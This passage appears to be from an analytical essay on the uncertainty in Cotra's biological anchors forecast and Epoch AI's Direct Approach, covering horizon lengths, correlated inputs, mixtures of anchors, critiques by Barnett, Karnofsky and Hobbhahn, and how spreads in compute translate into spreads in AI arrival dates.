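Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She divided this range "somewhat arbitrarily" into three parts of 3 OOM each, one for each neural network anchor:

| Anchor | Range in subjective seconds | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 10^3 | 32 seconds |
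| Medium horizon | 10^3 to 10^6 | 8.8 hours |
| Long horizon | 10^6 to 10^9 | 1 year |

Each range is log-uniform. Her draft gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but this is evidently a slip, since it would put the median at about two months instead of the stated year. A lower end of 10^6 seconds, which Epoch AI also gives, fits both the stated median and the stated width of 3 OOM.

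The argument for a long horizon starts from how efficiently people learn. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and that developers would probably have to train this ability directly, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution presumably selected animals for the same ability, over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes that long to tell which of two learners is better, each data point could require a year of experience.

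There are also good reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human reviewers can reward actions right away if they are likely to pay off later. A model might also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long plans. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota had a horizon of about 2 minutes in a game that lasts about 20, but it beat skilled players because its fast tactical play made up for weaker strategy.

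A task usually involves skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on how much of the training data goes to the long ones. In one of Cotra's examples, a fraction q of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody has measured q, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 shortens the effective horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes, a difference of more than 5 OOM.

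Experiments since 2020 support the form of the calculation better than they support any particular value of H. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* summarizes a 2023 study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The study covered Dota, simpler video games, and a toy task based on handwritten digits. Training compute followed a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to the one for language models, but the multiplier varied a lot between environments.

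*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that forecasters cannot use horizon length in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI. They cannot measure horizon length accurately, and developers can save compute with techniques such as curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easier tasks first.

One possible remedy is to estimate each phase of training separately. Language models learn first by predicting the next token, where the horizon is one token, and later from human feedback, where it is arguably longer. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* proposes adding up the phases but does not test the idea. If 99% of data points had a horizon of one second and 1% had a horizon of one hour, the average would be 37 seconds, close to the median of the short-horizon anchor.

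*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) isolates the effect of length in a more recent experiment, using tasks with the same rules and reasoning that differ only in how many actions it takes to succeed. Longer sequences alone made training unstable, because the models rarely succeeded and it was hard to identify which actions had led to success. Shortening the horizon stabilized training and improved performance on long tasks. Long horizons are therefore an obstacle, as the long-horizon anchor assumes, though developers can sometimes avoid them, as the short-horizon anchor assumes. The experiment measures length in actions, so it does not give a value for H in subjective seconds.

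### Multiplying the medians

For the medium-horizon anchor, F is 10^16, H is 10^4.5 and P is 3 × 10^14. For the remaining input, K, Cotra uses 1,700 in a worked example about a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. The formula printed in that example uses 10^11 parameters, but the stated answer of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is correct only for the 3 × 10^9 parameters she assumes just beforehand.

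With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the medium-horizon model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. The product is

10^16 × 10^4.5 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra reports a median of 3 × 10^34, about seven times lower. The reconstruction's figures for data give 5 × 10^33, about six times lower than her median. A K of about 200 fits better:

| Anchor | Product with K = 1,700 | Product with K = 200 | Reported median |
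|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^31 | 10^31 |
| Medium horizon | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 2 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^37 | 10^38 |
| Genome | 4 × 10^34 | 4 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^33 |

The reported medians are heavily rounded. The three neural network anchors differ only in H, whose median rises by 3 OOM from one anchor to the next, but the reported requirements rise by 3.5 OOM each time. Epoch AI lists 10^32 and 10^37 for the short and long horizons, which makes the steps 2.5 OOM. At best, these medians are reliable to within about an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the width of each distribution.

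### The genome, lifetime and evolution anchors

The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome contains about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, and Cotra used that number as the median for P. The byte count is quite certain, but she added 3 OOM of uncertainty on either side to match what she had assumed for the model-to-brain multiplier. The horizon is log-uniform between 1 and 32 years.

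Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a model with so few parameters for its computing rate. Existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass, and this model would need to perform millions. She found the anchor more plausible as an estimate of how many long-horizon data points an ordinary network would need.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) to get 10^24 FLOP. She then applied a multiplier with a median of 3 OOM, a standard deviation of about 5 OOM and a longer tail toward high values. Some evidence supports the median. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and in Christiano's comparison human artifacts cost 3 to 5 OOM more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She still called the choice, in effect, "somewhat arbitrary", and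 she based the standard deviation on her beliefs about algorithmic progress.

The brain's computing rate has a spread of 1.2 OOM, compared with 5 OOM for the resulting estimate, so it accounts for only about 6% of the variance.

This gives a median of 10^27 FLOP and a large probability that developers could already have afforded the training run in 2020. Cotra considered that unlikely, because some company would by then have trained such a model or at least made a lot of money from a weaker one. She removed all the probability below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used for AlphaStar, and a gradually shrinking share of it between 10^23 and 10^27. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, and its median rose to 10^28. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others less than 5%.

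The same adjustment would remove more of the distribution today, because the largest known training run used about 5,000 times as much compute as AlphaStar's. Anyone who does not consider current systems transformative has reason to cut the distribution at a higher point than Cotra did.

The evolution anchor multiplies the about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^25 FLOP/s, the total computation of all the animals alive at a typical moment, to get 10^41 FLOP. Cotra reached the 10^25 figure by assuming 10^21 creatures that each compute about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s. She again applied a multiplier with a standard deviation of about 5 OOM, this time with a median of 0 OOM and a longer tail toward low values.

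She could have argued for a lower median, since developers can use smaller populations than nature did and give clearer feedback than survival does. She left it at 10^41, partly to keep the report simple and partly because she might have underestimated evolution's computation in other ways, for example by leaving out whatever came before true neurons. She described this as "an easy fudge" and said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

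## How powers, shared inputs and mixed hypotheses set the total width

The uncertainty in the compute requirement depends on how uncertain each factor is and on the power to which the formula raises it. It also depends on whether two factors vary with the same underlying quantity and on how the forecaster combines anchors that disagree.

### Exponents and correlations

Suppose the formula for the requirement C raises each factor Xᵢ, with spread sᵢ, to a fixed power mᵢ. If ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the logarithms of Xᵢ and Xⱼ, the variance of log C is

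s² = Σ mᵢ² sᵢ² + 2 Σ mᵢ mⱼ ρᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the second sum covers every pair of factors. For independent factors, only the first sum remains.

Even weak correlations add up, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of factors. For nine factors with a spread of 1 OOM each, a correlation of 0.3 between every pair raises the total spread from 3 to 5.5 OOM.

A positive correlation between two factors narrows the result when the formula divides one by the other. Their exponents then have opposite signs, so errors in the same direction partly cancel.

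### Model size enters twice

Cotra's formula includes the product F × P^0.8, where F is a model's computing rate and P is its number of parameters. She set P equal to F divided by about 30, so F and P are perfectly correlated and the product is proportional to F^1.8.

If F has a spread of 2 OOM, the two terms together have a spread of 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 OOM. If a simulation instead drew P independently of F with the same 2 OOM spread, the terms would contribute 2 and 1.6 OOM, for a combined spread of only 2.6 OOM and about half the variance.

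Cotra wrote that shifting F by 1 OOM shifts training FLOP by about 2 OOM. The exact figure is 1.8 OOM with her central exponent, and 2 OOM if data needs grow in proportion to parameters. This effect was one of her reasons for moving the lifetime anchor's median up by more than 1 OOM. In the neural network anchors, the 1 OOM she allowed for less efficient architectures had already added almost 2 OOM to training compute.

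The correlation is perfect only because she fixed the ratio of F to P. If the ratio were instead log-uniform over the 4 OOM she considered plausible, the combined spread would rise only from 3.6 to 3.7 OOM.

The spreads estimated earlier, 1.2 OOM for the brain's computing rate and 1.8 OOM for the model's rate relative to the brain's, combine to give F a spread of 2.2 OOM. This contributes 3.9 OOM to the spread of the requirement. Adding the uncertainty about data and horizon length gives a total spread of about 4.4 OOM within each neural network anchor, and F accounts for about 80% of the total variance.

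Model size contributes much more to the width of the requirement than horizon length does, because model size has an exponent of 1.8 and horizon length enters the formula only once. This holds even though Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and its spread across the short, medium and long anchors, about 2.4 OOM, is slightly larger than that of F.

The genome anchor is narrower, which Cotra attributed mainly to its narrower distribution for the number of parameters, P. The lack of a link between P and F probably matters more. If P and F are independent in this anchor, they contribute 2.6 OOM together instead of 3.9. Even if P were as uncertain as in the neural network anchors, they would contribute only 2.8 OOM.

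### The Direct Approach and its large exponent

Exponents have a much larger effect in Epoch AI's Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed it in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, partly because they considered Cotra's model too complex, with too many free variables and a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude. They inferred the compute requirement from a scaling law (a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data) rather than from a comparison with biology.

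The premise is that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent. The measure, called k-performance, is the average amount of output the judging expert needs to see to tell the two apart reliably. Most chess games end in fewer than 250 moves, so if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognize a chess program, the program probably plays at grandmaster level or better.

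For language models, the derivation has four steps:

1. A model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts text. The Chinchilla scaling law puts it at L = E + A/P^a + B/D^b, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because human writing is not fully predictable.
2. The excess loss, L − E, is the average evidence per token that a machine wrote the text. An ideal judge adds up this evidence until reaching the desired certainty. Halving the excess loss therefore doubles the number of tokens the judge needs.
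3. Human judges use evidence less well than an ideal judge. They need more tokens by a slowdown factor, S.
4. If a developer divides a compute budget C optimally between parameters and data, the excess loss falls in proportion to C^(−ab/(a + b)). With the published values of 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b, the exponent is −0.15.

The text length k is therefore proportional to S × C^0.15. Solving for compute gives

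C ∝ (k/S)^6.5.

The relationship between compute and k-performance, which Barnett and Besiroglu describe as linear, is a straight line only on the logarithmic axes of their graph. Doubling the length of text that must pass as human raises the compute requirement about 90-fold, and a tenfold increase in length raises it by 6.5 OOM.

Epoch AI's staff estimated both inputs, and the report averaged their answers. For k, the 15th and 85th percentiles were 3,129 and 141,714 tokens. For the slowdown factor S, they were 9.85 and 289. These ranges correspond to spreads of 0.8 and 0.7 OOM, so the ratio k/S has a spread of about 1.07 OOM if the two are independent. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a spread of 7.0 OOM in compute.

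The original report's plot is consistent with this calculation. Its axis for probability per OOM of compute runs up to 0.06, and a normal curve with a spread of 7.0 OOM would peak at 0.057. The median requirement is about 10^35 FLOP, and there is roughly a 7% probability that the requirement is below 10^25 FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu likewise note that their distribution gives some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used.

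The 90% range is about 23 orders of magnitude wide, although the two inputs that produce it are each uncertain by less than one. That is at least as wide as the range criticized in Cotra's work.

The choice of threshold matters just as much. Epoch AI based k on the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* points out that one could instead require the AI to pass as human over a larger body of literature. Asking for ten papers instead of one would add 6.5 orders of magnitude to the compute needed. When Convergence Analysis varied both inputs in an interactive version of the forecasting model, the forecast was fairly sensitive to each.

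The two inputs may also be correlated. If judges are slow to recognize machine writing, passing a test of a given length proves less, so a forecaster who expects slow judges has reason to demand a longer text. The formula divides k by S, so a positive correlation would narrow the spread. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 7.0 to 4.9 OOM.

One advantage of the method is that researchers could measure the slowdown factor. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Researchers would then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need. If this determined the slowdown factor exactly, the spread would fall to 5.2 OOM and the 90% range would shrink by about 6 OOM. The uncertainty about k would remain, and for many tasks researchers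 may have little besides intuition for estimating it.

### Rescaling an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a cheaper way to automate good reasoning than imitating human writing almost perfectly. Epoch AI's interactive version, published later in 2023, therefore scaled the distribution by 5/7 around 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. In terms of the exponent of ten, the adjustment is

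new exponent = 25 + 5/7 × (old exponent − 25).

This lowers a requirement of 10^35 FLOP to about 10^32 FLOP, and a requirement of 10^46 FLOP to 10^40 FLOP. It also reduces the spread from 7.0 to 5.0 orders of magnitude.

Lowering the center makes sense for an upper bound, but narrowing the spread is harder to justify. Epoch AI judged that the bound is probably no more than a few OOM too high if deep learning of this kind remains the dominant approach. Subtracting an uncertain amount, such as 3 OOM with a spread of 1 OOM, could express that judgment. If that amount were independent of the original estimate, the total spread would rise slightly, from 7 to 7.1 OOM. Scaling the spread by 5/7 instead assumes that the bound is too high by the most where the estimated requirement is highest. This may be true, but the stated reason does not establish it. The final width of 5 OOM depends on that assumption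 as much as on the scaling law.

### Coefficients that researchers fit together

The original calculation treats the scaling law as exact. Epoch AI's interactive version adds uncertainty about the law's coefficients, giving each a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 for A and B and 0.05 for a and b. It specifies no correlation between them.

At the median requirement, independent errors of this size would add a spread of about 4 OOM, almost all of it from the exponents a and b. Combining this with the uncertainty about k and S raises the total spread from 7.0 to about 8.0 OOM before the 5/7 adjustment.

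But the coefficients are not independent, because DeepMind's researchers estimated them together by fitting one formula to the results of more than 400 models. A higher b makes the formula's last term, B/D^b, fall faster as data increases, so B must also be higher to match the same results. For example, raising b from 0.28 to 0.33 makes the term about 3.5 times smaller at 10^11 tokens. To restore the original prediction, B would have to rise from 411 to about 1,460, which is 42 standard deviations above its mean in the interactive model. Drawing the coefficients independently therefore produces many scaling laws that fit the experiments badly.

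If A and B instead vary with their exponents so that the predictions stay the same at 10^10 parameters and 10^11 tokens, the coefficients add a spread of only 1.6 OOM, and the total is 7.1 OOM. Uncertain exponents still matter, because a small difference in slope produces a large difference in the prediction over a long extrapolation. Drawing the exponents independently of A and B overstates this effect because it also lets the curve move away from the data.

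Neither calculation accounts for errors in the data or in the form of the law. Convergence Analysis reports that Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in the published Chinchilla results, and that correcting them brought the model's forecast dates forward. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the formula might fail over so many OOM. Their method needs an excess loss far below that of the models used to fit the law, so the 7 OOM width depends on a very long extrapolation.

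### Mixing rival anchors

Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about the compute requirement, so she combined them in a mixture rather than multiplying them. Each simulation trial selects one anchor, with probability equal to its weight, and then draws a requirement from that anchor's distribution.

| Anchor | Weight | Median (FLOP) | Spread within the anchor (OOM) | Share of variance between medians |
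|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 5.1 | 20% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 4.4 | 23% |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3.1 | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 4.4 | 0% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 4.4 | 17% |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 5.4 | 39% |
| None of these | 10% | not specified | not specified | not included |

The weights and medians are Cotra's. She showed most of the distributions' widths only in charts, so the spreads in the table are calculated from her inputs and the public reconstruction. These spreads leave out the effect of ruling out compute requirements that developers had already exceeded.

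Without the last row, the weighted average of the medians is about 10^34.5 FLOP, and the spread of the medians around it is 3.5 OOM. The mixture would therefore have a spread of 3.5 OOM even if every anchor were an exact number. The lifetime and evolution anchors have a sixth of the remaining weight but account for almost 60% of the variance between medians, because their medians are far from the average.

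The law of total variance adds the uncertainty within the anchors:

total variance = average variance within anchors + variance between anchors.

The within-anchor variance is an average using the anchors' weights. The between-anchor variance is strictly the variance of the anchors' means on a logarithmic scale, which are close to their medians here. The two variances are about 19.5 and 11.9, and their sum of 31.4 gives a total spread of 5.6 OOM. If every anchor had a spread of 3 OOM, the total spread would be 4.6 OOM, and with 5 OOM each it would be 6.1 OOM.

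A mixture of the anchors is wider than an average of them because it assumes that one anchor is right and the others are wrong, so the differences between anchors add to the spread. If a forecaster instead treated the anchors as six independent measurements of the same quantity and took the weighted average of their logarithms, the errors would partly cancel and the spread would be only about 2 OOM. The anchors share too many assumptions to be reasonably treated as independent, but even if their errors were perfectly correlated, the average would have a spread of only 4.4 OOM.

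Cotra set the weights by judging a few cumulative probabilities. She thought there was about a 90% chance that 2020 algorithms would need no more compute than the evolution anchor, and an 80% chance that they would need no more than the long-horizon anchor. One argument for the 90% was that AlphaStar was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, even though its entire training run used less computation than she estimated for a single second of evolution.

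She then gave weights to the anchors that need less compute. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because training shortcuts might reduce a horizon of months to one of hours or days. She gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. The long-horizon and evolution anchors got the remaining weight.

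Cotra acknowledged that others could reasonably choose different weights. She could understand a probability of about one third, instead of her 80%, that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would suffice. If the weight removed from those anchors went to the evolution anchor, the average of the medians would rise by almost 4 OOM, while the spread between them would increase only from 3.5 to 3.9 OOM.

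Cotra did not estimate how much compute would be needed in the "none of these" case, so the 10% reserved for it has no definite effect on the spread. Her chart uses an arbitrary distribution for it. Placing this 10% at 10^45 FLOP would raise the spread between hypotheses to 4.5 OOM, and placing it at 10^50 FLOP would raise it to 5.7 OOM. The total of 5.6 OOM therefore applies only if one of the six anchors is right.

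### How much of the width Cotra chose

Dividing the total variance of 31.4 among its sources shows how little of it comes from measurements.

| Source | Share of total variance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the anchors' medians | 38% | Choice of anchors and weights |
| Models' efficiency relative to the brain, and the matching allowance for the genome | 28% | Judgment, with a brief comparison of technologies |
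| Extra multipliers for the lifetime and evolution anchors | 13% | A chosen standard deviation of 5 OOM |
| The brain's computing rate | 12% | Neuroscience and judgment about the necessary detail |
| Amount of training data | 7% | Theory and experiments on smaller models |
| Horizon length within each anchor | 2% | Division of a plausible range into three parts |

Only about a fifth of the variance comes from the two inputs backed by substantial measurements, and those also involve judgment. Learning the brain's computing rate exactly would reduce the total spread only from 5.6 to 5.3 orders of magnitude.

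Cotra also started from the total width, so her judgments about the individual factors were not separate. She aimed for roughly 5 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction on top of the anchor, then divided it between model size and the growth of data needs according to which seemed more uncertain.

It is not clear how much probability "5 OOM either way" should cover. The standard deviation is 3 OOM if this is a 90% range, and 5 OOM if it means one standard deviation, as with the multipliers for the lifetime and evolution anchors. The reconstructed inputs of a neural network anchor give a standard deviation of 3.8 OOM, excluding uncertainty about the brain itself. That figure lies between the two, but it is not independent evidence for the width, since Cotra chose the inputs to produce roughly the total she wanted.

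In an estimate built up from separate factors, ignoring a real correlation between F and P would make the total too narrow. Cotra worked from the total downward, so if she had treated F and P as independent, she would presumably have given them wider distributions to reach the same total width. When the total is set first, the formula mainly determines how the uncertainty is divided among the factors.

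She limited the width within each anchor because a neural network anchor that gave a lot of probability to very small models would cover the same requirements as the lifetime anchor, and one that gave a lot to very large models would overlap with the evolution anchor. The distributions already overlap heavily. For instance, a requirement of 10^36 FLOP is within one spread of the medians of the genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors. Widening each anchor and adding more extreme anchors are therefore partly ways of expressing the same uncertainty.

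Choosing the total width first prevents cautious margins on separate factors from adding up to an excessive width, but the chosen total then needs its own justification. Cotra based the 5 OOM multipliers on her beliefs about algorithmic progress, so the width of the requirement partly reflects her views on how much better algorithms could become.

### Whether such a wide estimate is informative

Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra's model should do little to reduce uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. Barnett notes that her distribution gives non-negligible probability to compute requirements from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. This fits the calculated spread of 5.6 OOM, which puts about 97% of the probability in that range.

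Barnett's main objection was that Cotra used single best guesses for spending growth, the fall in computing prices and algorithmic progress, so her final distribution of dates included none of the uncertainty about them. He expected the dates to be much more spread out with reasonable ranges for these inputs. Before 2020 he had thought that advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and her report did not substantially change his mind.

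He also considered the price forecast too optimistic. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years for 50 years, whereas he cited an estimate of 3.5 years for the previous decade. Over 50 years, the difference is about 1.7 OOM. One reader replied that the recent trend for computing in general might understate progress for large AI training runs, which benefit from specialized chips and better networking. The reader also pointed out that more uncertainty would make an early arrival more likely.

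In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method against skeptics in general, without naming Barnett. He conceded that the estimates are very uncertain and that Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He did not think it could identify a most likely year in the way that a climate model tries to produce a best estimate by including every major influence on temperature.

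He used it instead to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

This kind of argument can hold even when the range of plausible compute requirements is very wide, because it matters less which requirement is correct if supply exceeds nearly all of them. Karnofsky's argument for 2060 relied on the projection that developers would by then be able to afford training runs for models ten times the size of the brain, on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once. His argument for 2100 relied on their being able to afford as much computation as evolution used.

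These bounds are consistent with what Barnett already believed. If "10 to 100 years" means a log-uniform distribution starting in 2020, it gives probabilities of about 20% by 2036, 60% by 2060 and 90% by 2100, all within Karnofsky's ranges. The model can therefore be useful against more extreme views while adding little for someone who started with a broad one. Barnett agreed that it was a useful rebuttal to the economist Robin Hanson's view that advanced AI is centuries away, but thought few people he knew had taken that view seriously.

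Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the supply of compute. Barnett quoted Karnofsky's earlier statement that developers would probably be able to afford even the most extreme training runs this century, and replied that this followed mainly from Cotra's assumption of rapidly falling prices. Under her conservative assumptions, developers would not come very close to affording evolution's computation by 2100. Karnofsky acknowledged that Cotra's growth estimates were very simple, but did not expect better ones to change the overall picture radically. If they did, his bounds for 2060 and 2100 would weaken even with the same distribution of the compute requirement.

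## From a spread in compute to a spread in arrival dates

Barnett and Karnofsky disagreed mostly about how fast the supply of compute would grow. The growth rate affects both the median arrival date and the uncertainty around it. If effective compute grows by g OOM a year, a gap of d OOM takes d/g years to close, and a standard deviation of s OOM in the requirement becomes a standard deviation of s/g years in the arrival date.

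### Dividing by the growth rate

Growth of 3.6 times a year is 0.56 OOM a year, and growth of 10.7 times a year is 1.03 OOM a year. A 4 OOM spread in the requirement therefore becomes a spread in arrival dates of 7.2 years at the slower rate and 3.9 years at the faster one. Faster growth makes the median date earlier and narrows the range of dates, even if nobody has learned anything new about the requirement.

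This conversion assumes that growth in compute supply never slows. Suppose the median gap is 10 OOM, the spread is 3 OOM and supply grows by 1 OOM a year. The 90% range for arrival is then 5.1 to 14.9 years. If growth drops to 0.25 OOM a year after year 10, the median and earlier dates stay the same, but the upper end of the range moves to year 30. If supply stops growing after gaining 14 OOM, there is a 9% chance that it never reaches the amount needed for advanced AI.

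Limits on spending and hardware have this lopsided effect because they take effect only after supply has met the lower requirements. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that in Cotra's model, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025 to 2040. Growth then slows as spending approaches her cap of 1% of GDP, and eventually spending grows only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. At that rate, spending takes 78 years to grow tenfold.

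The effect is visible in Cotra's results. Her 10th percentile was about 2032, her median about 2052, and her 75th percentile about 2085. With a normal distribution and steady growth, the 75th percentile would be near 2062, about half as far from the median as the 10th. Part of the difference comes from the 10% probability she assigned to all her anchors being too low.

### When the growth rate is uncertain too

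Forecasters don't know the growth rate exactly either. Suppose it is normally distributed with mean g and standard deviation σ, and independent of the requirement. Advanced AI is affordable by year t if the growth accumulated by then is at least as large as the gap. The accumulated growth has mean gt and standard deviation σt. Since the two quantities are independent, their variances add, and

P(arrival by year t) = Φ((gt − d) / √(s² + σ²t²)),

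where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. A correlation between growth and the requirement would add a third term under the square root.

The table uses the same example, with a gap of 10 OOM, a spread of 3 OOM and growth of 1 OOM a year. In the last column, growth has a standard deviation of 0.25 OOM, so growth within one standard deviation of the mean is between 5.6 and 18 times a year.

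| Arrival | Growth known | Growth uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Within 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| After 15 years | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| After 20 years | 0.04% | 4.3% |

The late tail grows most because an error in the growth rate accumulates. By year 5 it adds a standard deviation of 1.25 OOM to the supply of compute, compared with 3 OOM from the requirement. The two are equal in year 12, and by year 20 the growth rate contributes 5 OOM. The early end of the 90% range moves from 5.1 to 4.7 years, and the late end moves from 14.9 to 19.4 years.

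The calculation assumes that growth is unknown but constant, so a forecaster who overestimates it makes the same error every year. If growth instead varied independently from year to year with the same standard deviation, fast and slow years would mostly cancel out. The probability of arrival after year 20 would then be about 0.09%, hardly more than with known growth. The late tail therefore depends mainly on uncertainty about the long-run average.

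### Fixed growth rates in Cotra's forecast

As Barnett pointed out, Cotra used single best guesses for growth. For algorithmic progress, she assumed the compute requirement would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

Hadshar tested how much these choices matter by keeping Cotra's requirement distribution and replacing the growth inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. There, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted computing prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. They expected prices to halve every 4.1 years, instead of Cotra's 2.5, and spending to double every 8.4 years. They also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their forecast was for image recognition, a narrower task. Using their median forecasts moved the model's median arrival date from about 2050 to about 2090 and lowered the probability of arrival by 2050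 from 46% to 20%.

Spending growth made the biggest difference. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, a forecast that was already too low by 2023. Their inputs are therefore poor evidence for a date of 2090, but they show that a model's output can depend heavily on a few fixed growth rates even when its distribution for the compute required is very wide.

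In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn objected to the single values as Barnett had, calling the model overconfident, and asked for distributions that change over time. He also disagreed with several of the values:

| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn's best guess (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Time for computing prices to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
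| Model's FLOP/s relative to the brain's | 10 | 0.3 |
| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2025 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 |

Only part of the 16-year change in the median comes from faster growth. Hobbhahn also moved weight toward the anchors that need less compute, for example by cutting the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. Together with the smaller model, this lowers the central requirement by about 3 OOM, equivalent to seven to nine years of growth at Cotra's rates.

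His revision also narrowed the range of dates, although he thought the original was already too narrow. The 10th and 75th percentiles are 53 years apart in Cotra's version and 27 in his, because he also used single values for growth and his central requirement was closer to what developers could already afford. He tried to correct for the narrow range by hand in a separate personal estimate, which had a median of 2041 and allowed for disruptions such as wars and pandemics. By December 2023 he had moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

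### Epoch AI's simulation of dates

The interactive model that Epoch AI published in 2023 does what Hobbhahn asked for, at least in part. It combines the Direct Approach's requirement with uncertain growth and uncertain limits, and draws each of them separately. One trial works as follows:

1. Draw a compute requirement.
2. Draw a growth rate for spending, with an 80% range of 146% to 246% a year, starting from $61 million for the largest run in 2023. Also draw a ceiling, with an 80% range of 0.0137% to 1.46% of gross world product.
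3. Draw a rate of algorithmic progress, based on the 0.4 OOM a year measured in computer vision, and multiply it by a factor for how much faster or slower other kinds of model improve. Also draw the headroom, the total further gain that is possible.
4. Project how many FLOP a dollar will buy, from the trend in the best chips plus a limited gain from specialized hardware.
5. Find the first year in which spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain exceeds the requirement.

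The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of trials in which supply has exceeded the requirement by then. To apply a limit l to a projected value v, the model replaces v with l(1 − e^(−v/l)), which makes growth slow gradually. The result is almost equal to v while v is far below l, and is 63% of l when v equals l.

The model's arrival dates have a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The probability of arrival is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The 90th percentile is 55 years after the median, while the 10th percentile is four years before it.

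A rough calculation shows where the late tail comes from. The largest training run in the model used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and the median requirement was around 10^32, so compute would have to grow by about 1.1 OOM a year to close the gap by 2029. If that growth rate were known and never slowed, a spread of 5 OOM in the requirement would put the 90th percentile arrival date near 2035. Giving the growth rate a standard deviation of 0.25 OOM a year would move that date only to about 2036.

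The limits must therefore account for most of the remaining half century. Gross world product was about $117 trillion in 2023, so the 80% range for the spending ceiling runs from about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. Spending that triples every year reaches the ceiling in five to ten years, and afterward it can grow only with the world economy, at about 2% a year. In any trial with a high requirement and little headroom, advanced AI then has to wait for better hardware and may never arrive. Epoch AI took the ranges for headroom and several other inputs from an internal poll, so the 2084 figure depends a good deal on staff judgment about distant limits.

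The arrival dates are sensitive to changes in the inputs. Until October 2023, the 80% range for spending growth was 34% to 91% a year, based on the largest training runs. Epoch AI then switched to the trend for all significant runs, and the new range lies entirely above the old one. A forecaster's 80% range can therefore exclude the value they will prefer a few months later.

The other change is that the results now include trials in which advanced AI does not arrive by 2100. Epoch AI originally left these out and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Doing that with the current results would move the 90th percentile from 2084 to before 2050. Epoch AI cautions that models of this kind, which extrapolate trends without modeling the economics behind them, can overstate the probability of very late dates.

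### Checking the growth rates against the record

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in Tom Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's, with the trends Epoch AI had since measured. Scott Alexander used this comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) to explain why Cotra's median now looks about twenty years too late. He concluded that her decisive error was in estimating the rate of algorithmic progress.

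The two accounts give different figures for total growth in effective compute:

| Source of the growth rate | Times a year | OOM a year | Years per 4 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
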